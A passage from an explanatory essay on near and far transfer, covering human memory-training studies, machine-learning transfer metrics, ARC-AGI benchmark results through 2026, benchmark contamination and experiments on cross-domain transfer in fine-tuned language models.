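*Near and far transfer: Is music special?* objected to how Sala and Gobet had separated near from far outcomes, and found a significant effect when it reanalysed a later dataset of theirs on music training. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* estimated far transfer at 0.23 in people with mild cognitive impairment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.35 to 0.81, and one trial reported a much larger effect than the others. An average far-transfer effect close to zero seems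 well supported, but the effect of any particular programme is less certain.

Even the near transfer may not be an improvement in memory itself. Sala and colleagues reason that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is closely related to reasoning, so training that improved one should have improved the other. Because reasoning did not improve, they think people probably just got better at a certain type of memory test.

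### Is far transfer too much to ask?

People are the standard example of general intelligence, yet training them in one task apparently does little to improve their performance on unrelated ones. If general intelligence required far transfer from training, people would probably not qualify. Detterman (1993) went further and argued that transfer is not an important part of the explanation of intelligence. However, *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a literature in which some researchers find transfer almost nowhere and others find it everywhere.

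Even so, people learn new tasks quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small video games that come with no instructions, so players have to work out both the goal and the rules. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen it before. Most of the games take a person only a few minutes. No one had trained these players on something similar, and a study of memory drills would not detect the ability they showed. Sala and colleagues similarly describe people who excel in several fields as faster learners in general, not as people whose skill in one field carried over to another.

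Adults who start memory training already have decades of experience, and much of what they learned from it may transfer very widely. The experiments measure only what a little more training adds. Sala and colleagues themselves cite evidence that years of schooling have a modest but fairly consistent effect on general ability. A foundation model, too, may have already learned much that transfers widely during pretraining. So if a little further training on one task does not help with another, that is weak evidence against general intelligence in a person or a model.

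Far transfer can still be good evidence when it does occur, because shared content is less likely to explain it. But a researcher who looks only for higher scores may miss the ability people most clearly have, which is to learn new things fast.

### Measures that can disagree

Thorndike and Woodworth saw this gap in their own work. They had tested whether practice raised people's performance on a second task, and noted that it might instead help people to improve faster at that task. Machine learning researchers have separate measures for these effects:

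- The zero-shot score is the system's score on the target task before it has trained on that task at all.
- The initial gain, which Taylor and Stone call "jumpstart", is the zero-shot score minus the starting score of a system that never learned the source task.
- Time to threshold is how much training on the target the system needs to reach a chosen score.
- Final performance is the score at which it stops improving.

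Taylor and Stone also describe a transfer ratio. It is the extra total reward a system earns with transfer while learning the target task, divided by the total reward it earns without transfer.

Other measures suit a system that learns a whole series of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the system on every task each time it finishes training on one. With R(i, j) as its accuracy on task j just after training on task i, b(i) as the accuracy of an untrained network on task i, and T as the number of tasks, they define:

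forward transfer = average of R(i−1, i) − b(i), for tasks 2 to T

backward transfer = average of R(T, i) − R(i, i), for tasks 1 to T−1

Forward transfer is an average initial gain. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on performance on earlier tasks. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when it is strongly negative.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose one agent trains on programming and then on legal questions, while an otherwise identical agent trains on legal questions only. The invented scores below are for legal questions, and neither agent improves after 400 examples.

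| Legal examples seen | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming first | 30% | 50% | 60% | 64% | 65% |
| Legal questions only | 10% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |

Learning programming first raises the initial score by 20 points and cuts the number of examples needed to reach 60% from 300 to 200. But it lowers final performance by 10 points, and the agent that learned programming never reaches 70%. If the reward is the sum of the five scores, the transfer ratio is (269 − 220) ÷ 220, or about 0.22. Five more tests at the final scores would make the ratio slightly negative. Taylor and Stone warn that the ratio depends on how long the agents keep learning unless both reach the same final performance.

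"Forward transfer" has more than one definition, and the choice of definition can change whether the result is positive or negative. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure gives 30 − 10 = +20 points here. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines forward transfer as accuracy after training on the new task, minus the accuracy of a separate model trained only on that task, which gives 65 − 75 = −10 points. If the first agent's programming score meanwhile fell from 80% to 72%, backward transfer would be −8 points.

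The example also shows that an agent can reach a threshold sooner without learning faster. The agent that learned programming goes from 30% to 60% in 200 examples, and the other agent makes the same improvement between its 100th example and its 300th. The first agent reaches 60% sooner only because of its head start, which could be due to shared content. Comparing how quickly the two agents improve from the same score makes more sense as a test of whether one has become a better learner.

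Assessing transfer also requires deciding whether to count the training on the source task. Taylor and Stone observe that most methods treat this training as already done. If a system trained on 10,000 programming examples and then needed 100 fewer examples to learn legal questions, it used far more examples than it saved. A measure like Chollet's, which penalises prior knowledge and practice, would take that into account.

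Zero-shot scores depend on instructions as well. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did not expect much zero-shot transfer when only a number identified each task, because a number does not describe what the task requires. A language model that receives a description in plain English has a much better chance, so two systems should get the same description before they are compared.

None of these measures accounts for how far apart the tasks are. Taylor and Stone consider all of their measures unsuitable for comparisons between domains. A twenty-point gain from transfer between Python and Java may be less impressive than a five-point gain from transfer between Python and contract law, but judging that requires some measure of the distance between tasks.

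### Distance as shared description

One approach is to measure how much shorter describing two tasks together is than describing them separately. A program that does both tasks needs only one copy of any part they share, so the more they share, the shorter it can be than two separate programs put together. If the tasks have nothing in common, the joint program will be about as long as the two separate ones combined.

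*ARC-AGI-3* used a version of this to check that its games were different enough from each other. It considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their two separate solutions joined end to end.

Suppose one game takes 400 lines of code to solve and another takes 600, for a total of 1,000 lines. If someone writes a 480-line program that solves both, the saving is 52% and the games are too similar for transfer between them to count. If the shortest program anyone can write for both has 700 lines, the saving is 30% and the games are different enough.

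The 480-line program in the failing pair solves the second game, so that game never needed 600 lines. In general, a program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either one, so it can't be less than half as long as the two shortest solutions joined. Applied strictly to shortest programs, the test would fail only pairs in which one program solves both games and neither game has a shorter solution. Two games with 1,000-line solutions could share 900 of those lines and still pass, because a joint program would need 900 + 100 + 100 = 1,100 lines, 45% fewer than the 2,000 in the two separate solutions.

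In practice the test catches more than this, because programmers rarely find the shortest solution. It seems reasonable as a quick screen for near-duplicates, which is how the foundation used it, alongside a requirement that games be unlike existing video games. But passing it is not good evidence that two games are far apart. The number of lines saved as a share of the shorter solution would be more informative. That share is 300 ÷ 400 = 75% for the pair that passed above, and 90% for the pair that shares 900 lines.

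The result also depends on the programming language. Suppose that the 300 lines shared by the 400-line and 600-line solutions find a path through a maze. In a language with a built-in command for this, the solutions shrink to 101 and 301 lines, and the joint program to 401. The saving drops from 30% to about 0.2%, although the games are the same. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure has the same problem on a larger scale. The problem is especially difficult for foundation models, because pretraining has given them the equivalent of a huge number of built-in commands, and no one has a list of them.

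No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so the result also depends on who writes the programs and how hard they look for common structure. A skilled programmer may notice that two games with different graphics follow the same rule, while another writes two unrelated solutions. A player might also miss the connection, so shared code does not guarantee transfer. The method also requires tasks that a compact program can solve. No one can write a few hundred lines of code that answer legal questions or judge a research paper, so a list of differences like Barnett and Ceci's is more practical for most of the tasks people want AI to do.

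### Three pairs of tasks

Recent experiments on AI systems have tested transfer from one coding benchmark to another, from office tasks to coding, and from judging research papers to grading mathematics. Several of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions apply poorly to software. For instance, saved weights and code do not fade during a delay between learning and test. The nearest equivalent of physical place is the computer environment, with its files and tools. The comparison below describes typical versions of these tasks.

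| | Coding to coding | Office tasks to coding | Judging papers to grading mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Same | Mostly different | Different, with some overlap in technical papers |
| Learned skill | Reading, editing and testing code | Following a brief, handling files, checking the result | Comparing work with a standard |
| Purpose | Working software | A finished document or a working program | A verdict on someone else's work |
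| Environment | Files and a command line | Often the same kinds of tools | Often text alone |
| Form of the answer | A change to code | Different | A decision or grade in both |

Moving between two coding benchmarks is near transfer in almost every respect. The programming languages and project sizes may differ, but an agent that learns to run the tests before submitting its work should do better on both. An improvement on the second benchmark shows that the agent did not merely adapt to the peculiarities of the first, but it is only weak evidence of abilities outside programming.

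Office work and coding are further apart in subject matter, but both may require an agent to open files, call tools in the right format, keep track of a long list of requirements and recognise when it has finished. If the original agent often failed because its tool calls were malformed, training on either job could fix that and raise its score on the other. Such a gain would be useful, but much narrower than the phrase "office skills transfer to programming" suggests.

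Judging papers and grading mathematics differ in subject but are similar in form. In both, an agent reads technical work and chooses a verdict from a short list, and researchers can score the agent by its agreement with human experts. A language model that is too generous with papers may also be too generous with proofs, in which case telling it to be stricter could improve both scores. Thorndike and Woodworth's subjects similarly learned that they guessed too low and raised their guesses for new shapes.

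When the agent is software, researchers can test for such an element directly. They can give the original agent only the instruction to be stricter, run it on the mathematics, and see how much of the improvement appears. If nearly all of it does, the two tasks shared a bias that was easy to correct. If most of it doesn't, something else carried over, and they can repeat the test with the next likely element, such as a checklist or a fixed answer format.

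## Whether the target task was new to the system

A target task can have little in common with the source task and still be familiar to the system. Suppose an agent practises programming and then scores higher on a set of chemistry questions. Those questions may have been in the pretraining data of the agent's model, and the practice may only have made the agent better at presenting answers it already had. Subtracting a baseline score taken before the practice removes only part of the effect of this exposure, because the practice can bring out knowledge from pretraining that the baseline did not reflect.

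### Three kinds of exposure

The best-known reason a task may not be new to a model is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in its training data. This often happens by accident, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its problems come from public projects that have already published the fixes.

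A model can also train on the test task without ever seeing a test item, much as a student works through ten years of old exam papers. This is honest, and the student may learn a lot, but the exam result then partly measures preparation for that exam.

Dense coverage means generating so many practice tasks of one type that almost any new task of that type closely resembles one of them. Suppose every puzzle in a benchmark applies two operations in order, chosen from a list of 50 such as "reflect the grid" or "recolour the largest shape". That makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible rules, so a developer who generates a million puzzles at random will cover each rule about 400 times. A secret test puzzle would contain new grids, but the model would have practised its rule hundreds of times. With four operations there are 6.25 million rules, and a million random puzzles would cover only about 15% of them.

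Keeping the test items secret prevents only one of these:

| Exposure | What the model met earlier | Do secret test items prevent it? | A more suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The test items or close copies | Mostly | Write the items after training has ended |
| Training on the test task | Other tasks of the same type | No | Give every system the same practice first |
| Dense coverage | Tasks close to almost any possible item | No | Use secret tasks whose rules differ from all public ones |

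### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, 2024) shows how far preparing models for a test can distort comparisons between them. The models it covers are now old, but its method is still useful. The study compared more than fifty language models on the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school-level math word problems). Models trained after November 2023 did better than earlier ones trained with the same amount of computing power.

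The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each benchmark and retested them. The older models improved more, and the newer models' lead largely disappeared. This suggests that the newer models had probably practiced that kind of question more, and were not better learners for their size. Another experiment supports this: on two other benchmarks, the newer models had no clear lead in the usual format, but gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU.

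Equal practice also affected results on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, models below that threshold score no better than guessing. After practice, models considerably smaller than the threshold beat guessing, so part of what had looked like a missing ability was unfamiliarity with the test.

In later work, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models' rankings often differed between benchmarks, but they agreed much more when every model first trained on practice material for each benchmark. A single underlying factor then explained most of the differences in scores. That is some evidence for a general capacity, although a factor that separates large models from small ones may mostly reflect how much computing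 power was used to train them.

For transfer, the same control means giving agents equal practice on the target task and then comparing their final performance. But outsiders usually can't fine-tune the leading companies' models this way. Equal practice would also invalidate the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are meant to test how well a system handles tasks it has not encountered before.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

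Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 together with the definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, for example that shapes fall until they hit something. The puzzles need only very basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. The official score comes from a set of puzzles that developers cannot see.

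For several years this worked well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the top score reached 53.5%, helped by test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on a puzzle's examples before answering. Language models did poorly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles whose rules involve more steps. People spend about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 for the originals.

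Scores on both sets are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top ARC-AGI-2 score in the annual competition, where entries have to run offline, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, thinks dense coverage explains part of the rise. The private puzzles were secret but resembled the public ones, and a computer can check any proposed solution. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this by having a model invent and solve more puzzles, training on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeating the process. This can produce millions of puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened with the leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

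The ARC Prize Foundation's evidence of prior exposure to ARC-AGI includes a response from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation presented the puzzles as grids of digits, and its prompt named neither the benchmark nor the colours that the digits stand for. Yet the model's reasoning included the correct ARC-AGI colours for two digits, green for 3 and magenta for 6.

That is good evidence that Gemini 3 had been exposed to ARC-AGI material. It is weaker evidence of dense coverage, because the public puzzles and programs that display them in colour have been online for years, and a model could learn the colour code from those without training on any generated puzzles.

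Very small models provide stronger evidence that preparation can replace broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained only on ARC data. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore not enough to distinguish a narrow specialist like this one from a system that could learn many other things. The model's design, which suits the grid format, also explains part of its score.

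### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones are harder because they combine what the player learned earlier. To rule out luck, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the easy first level.

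The foundation also made most of ARC-AGI-3 private. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games are harder, and their rules have limited overlap with those of the public games. The foundation uses half of the private games, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other half for the competition.

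Scores on the public games do not count. To show why, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. The foundation also tries to exclude what it calls domain-specific overfitting, where developers train a system on many similar games or write strategies for such games into its scaffold. Its official ranking is for systems that nobody has specially prepared, which makes it a test of developer-aware generalization. How well the ranking excludes specially prepared systems depends on what developers do in private.

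The score measures how efficiently the agent learns each game. For each level the agent completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human figure comes from a player near the middle of those who completed the level on their first try. If that person needed 10 actions and the agent took 100, the agent scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Without the square it would score 10%. The square is meant to penalise agents that succeed by trying nearly everything. Official runs stop an agent after five times the human number of actions, so in practice this agent would score zero, and the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

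Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose people need 10 actions on every level, and an agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 50 actions before it gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 4%, and its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) ÷ 15 = 0.108, or about 11%

The agent finished three of the five levels, and most people would say it had understood a good part of the game. So a low score can hide real progress. But an agent that completes only the first level, as efficiently as a person, gets 6.7% for that game. A model would reach an overall score of 0.5% by doing this in about one game in thirteen.

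### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the leading models scored about that much. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, is at 0.50% in *ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave slightly different figures, under scoring rules that compared models with the second-best human player, but these were all below 1% too. GPT-5.5 later reached 0.43%, according to Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Progress after that was extraordinarily fast, as a selection from ARC Prize's table shows:

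| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Part of the jump between July and September came from the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored only 62.7% with the foundation's minimal scaffold, though that is still eight times GPT-5.6's score.

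The table also shows that success on the puzzles did not guarantee success on the games. Inkling 2 Small solves nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 but scores only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Its results fit the view that models had become specialists in grid puzzles. They also fit the less damning explanation that the games require exploring, remembering what happened and setting a goal, which the puzzles don't test.

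ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run that scored 98.6%, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. Each level's baseline includes only people who finished that level.

Before the launch, the foundation's researchers thought that an AI able to solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person. They now describe an almost all-or-nothing pattern instead. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as people do.

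### Unfamiliar rules, familiar format

The best argument that GPT-6 Astra learned the rules during play is that it could hardly have known them in advance. The private games differ from the public ones, so a memorised sequence of moves would be useless, and trying everything would use too many actions. To finish in half as many moves as a person who completes the game, a system has to draw the right conclusions from very few observations.

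The model's notes support this. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand of its own. One note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. In another set-up, where the model could also write and run code, it built separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one that predicted how patrols would move. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to what people mean by working out how something works, although written notes don't fully record how a model reaches its decisions.

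The opposing argument is that the format was no longer new by September. Three games had been public since a preview in July 2025, and 25 since March 2026. A computer can check whether a player has won, so the loop that could produce millions of grid puzzles could also produce similar games. A model trained on enough of them would have learned that the first level teaches the controls, that clicking on an odd-looking cell often does something, and that later levels combine earlier rules. It would need less exploration than a person who had never seen such a game. Beating the human baseline could therefore reflect better learning, more relevant experience or both.

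The ARC-AGI-3 competition shows how much teams can raise their scores by preparing for a benchmark. Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. Faisal reports that the same team won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning systems can run offline. These teams built their systems for this benchmark, so their results are not developer-aware generalization, even on games they had never seen.

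The main question is whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games, which ARC Prize's analysis does not address. Targeted training could explain the speed of the rise, but so could a general improvement in keeping track of a long task, which would help on every level of every game. Models from Anthropic and Google had passed 97% by November, but that does little to settle the question because all the companies had access to the same public games and had the same reasons to prepare.

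The two explanations are compatible, because even a model that knows the format thoroughly has to find out what each private game requires. So the results are strong evidence that the best models can quickly learn new rules within a family of small games, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same in a kind of environment their developers had not anticipated. The scores at launch, which were below 1%, are more informative on that question because developers had had the least time to prepare, though the minimal scaffold probably lowered them somewhat.

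### What the foundation concludes

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By the foundation's measure, GPT-6 Astra learned these games more efficiently than people. The foundation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming AGI. It had announced before anyone came close to a perfect score that such a score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and no element of chance, whereas much of what people learn to do is open-ended.

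The foundation has good reason to replace each test once machines pass it. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and 135 games sample only a small part of that, so a new test in a new format is the natural way to find out whether a system's ability extends further. One could object that the foundation will then never have to admit that AGI has arrived. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", and the objection has some force because the foundation has not said which set of results would be enough.

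According to Faisal, the foundation's team pointed to evidence from outside the games in two mathematical results from 2026, OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The team sees the same abilities at work in these as in ARC-AGI-3: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The great advantage of an open problem as a test is that its solution can't have been in any model's training data. But the proofs don't rule out other kinds of exposure, because models have been trained on an enormous amount of related mathematics, and developers can generate as much practice as they like, since a computer can check formal proofs.

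The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The benchmark is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. If it differs enough from earlier ARC benchmarks, the first scores of models that finished training before its release will be better evidence of developer-aware generalization than those models' later scores.

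## Transfer in models whose weights are trained

Outsiders do not know what OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on before the model played the ARC-AGI-3 games. But several companies release models whose weights anyone can download. A researcher who trains such a model further on one kind of task knows exactly what that further training contained, though not what was in the pretraining data.

### The basic experiment

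The researcher trains a copy of a base model on a single domain, such as mathematics, and tests it on other domains. The researcher then compares its scores with those of two equally important controls, an unchanged copy and a copy trained for the same length of time on something else. The second control is needed because almost any further training can teach a model to finish its answers and put the result in the place the grading program checks. If training on mathematics raises a coding score by 10 points and training on history raises it by 8, only 2 of the 10 points are specific to mathematics.

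Models can improve after training that has almost no content. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which language models got better at mathematics even when the rewards in training were random or given for wrong answers. The effect is particularly strong in Alibaba's Qwen models, which most of the experiments below use.

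Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came close to the full design in *Breaking Barriers*. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a small reasoning model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, another on programming and the third on other subjects. They then tested all three on 16 benchmarks, including some in law, medicine and finance. No copy improved significantly overall outside its own domain. The math copy gained 3.1 percentage points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on the other domains combined, although its coding improved.

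Oddly, the third copy improved significantly at mathematics but got worse at the kind of question it had trained on. *Breaking Barriers* suggests this is because loosely structured reasoning includes the elements of structured reasoning. The improvement seems at least as likely to have come from training itself, regardless of the subject. If so, part of the math copy's gain in mathematics probably did too.

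The same team compared each of 18 published models, all trained by other developers, with the model it was trained from. On average, the 18 models gained 2.9 points in their training domains and lost 3.2 elsewhere, but the results varied widely. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its domain and lost 23 outside it, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in both.

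### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether the training method affects transfer. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on math problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, here written by the larger Qwen3-32B. One copy was trained on solutions written with a long reasoning phase, and another on solutions written without one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and gets a reward when the final answer is correct.

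| Benchmark (scores in %) | Base model | Fine-tuned, long reasoning | Fine-tuned, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
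| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score, while both kinds of fine-tuning lowered three of the five scores outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast in more than 20 models released by other teams.

The large gain on planning can't be mainly transfer from mathematical reasoning. The version fine-tuned without long reasoning improved by only 4.6 points in mathematics, yet it gained more on planning than either of the other two versions. The base model had never learned to answer questions in a set form, so all three versions most likely improved by learning to state a clear final answer. Planning accounts for about two thirds of the gains from reinforcement learning on the four reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics.

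The coding gain is better evidence of a general habit. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 10.9 points and fine-tuning lowered it, although both trained the model to answer math problems. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas fine-tuning raised the probability of many words irrelevant to the task. This fits the idea that the reinforcement-trained model learned to reconsider its steps. It also suggests that fine-tuning did more damage because a model has to change much more to imitate another model's text than to learn from its own attempts.

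Their summary measure, the Transferability Index, is harder to trust:

index = average relative gain on other benchmarks ÷ average relative gain on math benchmarks × 100%

A rise from 10.7 to 69.3 is a relative gain of 548%, so one benchmark with a low starting score can dominate the average. A small gain in mathematics inflates the index further. The version fine-tuned without long reasoning gets +741.5% for other reasoning tasks, even though it got worse on two of those four tasks.

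Later work makes the advantage of reinforcement learning look less dependable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reused the same math problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. What transfers therefore depends on the starting model as well as the training data.

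Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question by exhaustive search in 50% of attempts, by algebra in 30% and by recalling facts in 20%, and that training on mathematics favors search and algebra. In the extreme case of their theory, recall disappears and the other two keep their proportions, so algebra rises to 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%. A new task that requires algebra gets easier, and one that requires recall becomes impossible. The same training can therefore cause positive transfer to one task and negative transfer to another, even if the model carries out each strategy exactly as well as before.

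Cheng, Huang and colleagues counted the distinct strategies in the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before training and 16 after. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers, though some of these strategies may have been rare before training rather than new.

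### Where transfer stops

Cheng, Hao and colleagues ran the experiment with six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time and tested each copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science readily improved after training on another domain. Scores in the other three improved substantially only after training on the same domain.

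The researchers continued each run until the score levelled off, so that every copy had time to learn the answer format. They found the same pattern in the larger model, which follows instructions better from the start. The tests were not fully held out, because the researchers used average scores on those same tasks to choose which version of each copy to report. That may have inflated the gains a little, but it doesn't easily explain why some domains benefited and others didn't.

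They think the reason is pretraining. Web text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training of almost any kind can bring that knowledge out. Logic puzzles are rarer. In one kind, the zebra puzzle, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less on these puzzles, while the team's own model of that size, trained on all six domains, scored 39%. If training on mathematics had given the other models a general capacity for deduction, they should have done better.

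*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar result. Its model scored about 30% on puzzles after training on puzzles, and training on other domains brought little or no improvement.

Transfer can be strong between tasks that share a structure. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on six social tasks, two of which involve haggling over a price. Training on the first haggling task raised the score on the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. But the model trained on the second, which reached 0.838 on that task, was no better on average at the other five tasks than before. Training on scheduling greatly lowered the scores on one of the haggling tasks and on job interviews.

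Negative transfer also appears between more academic subjects, and the order of training affects it. In *When Domains Interact*, a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one that stopped after science. *CARE-RL* (2026) reports a milder case. Training only on mathematics raised a small Qwen model's math average from 53.5 to 61.7 but lowered its scores in conversation and instruction following by about one point each. When trained on instructions, then conversation, then mathematics, the model lost about a fifth of its initial gain on instructions.

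Training on harder problems can make the losses worse. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared training on a mixture of math problems with training on mostly hard ones. The hard set raised the score on AIME, a difficult competition, by 5.9 points. But it lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming exercises, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

One possible remedy is to train on all the domains together. In the six-domain study, mixed training did as well as separate training or better. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that mixed training did worse for mathematics, programming, conversation and instructions, clearly so in all but programming. The six reasoning domains may have conflicted less because nearly all of them have a definite correct answer, whereas conversation rewards a different style.

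### From games to mathematics

Games are useful for testing transfer to mathematics because they look nothing like math problems. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a language model by having it play games against itself, then tested it on mathematics. To find out what had carried over, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 math solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of math solutions. It calculated expected values, weighting outcomes by their probability, in 78% of games but only 28% of math solutions.

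That pattern makes sense if the model carried over a method and used it where it applied, since few math problems call for expected values. Case-by-case analysis is also general enough to be useful in law or medicine. But the percentages describe what the model wrote and don't show that this habit raised its scores.

*Play to Generalize* (2025) found more specific effects. Practice at Snake, which is played on a grid, helped most with coordinates and algebraic expressions, while practice at rotating three-dimensional objects helped with angles and lengths. Each game seems to share content, in an unfamiliar form, with the mathematics it helped with. Thorndike and Woodworth would have called this shared content identical elements. Training on both games helped across all the categories. *Stratagem* (2026) similarly got its best results on six of nine benchmarks by training on several games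 instead of one. A developer can therefore get broad gains by combining several narrow kinds of transfer, so breadth alone is poor evidence of a single general capacity.

### From office work to coding

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent's model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks, such as combining information from spreadsheets, calendars and web pages. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks was software engineering, though some involved using a command line. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning.

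| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (everyday software tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
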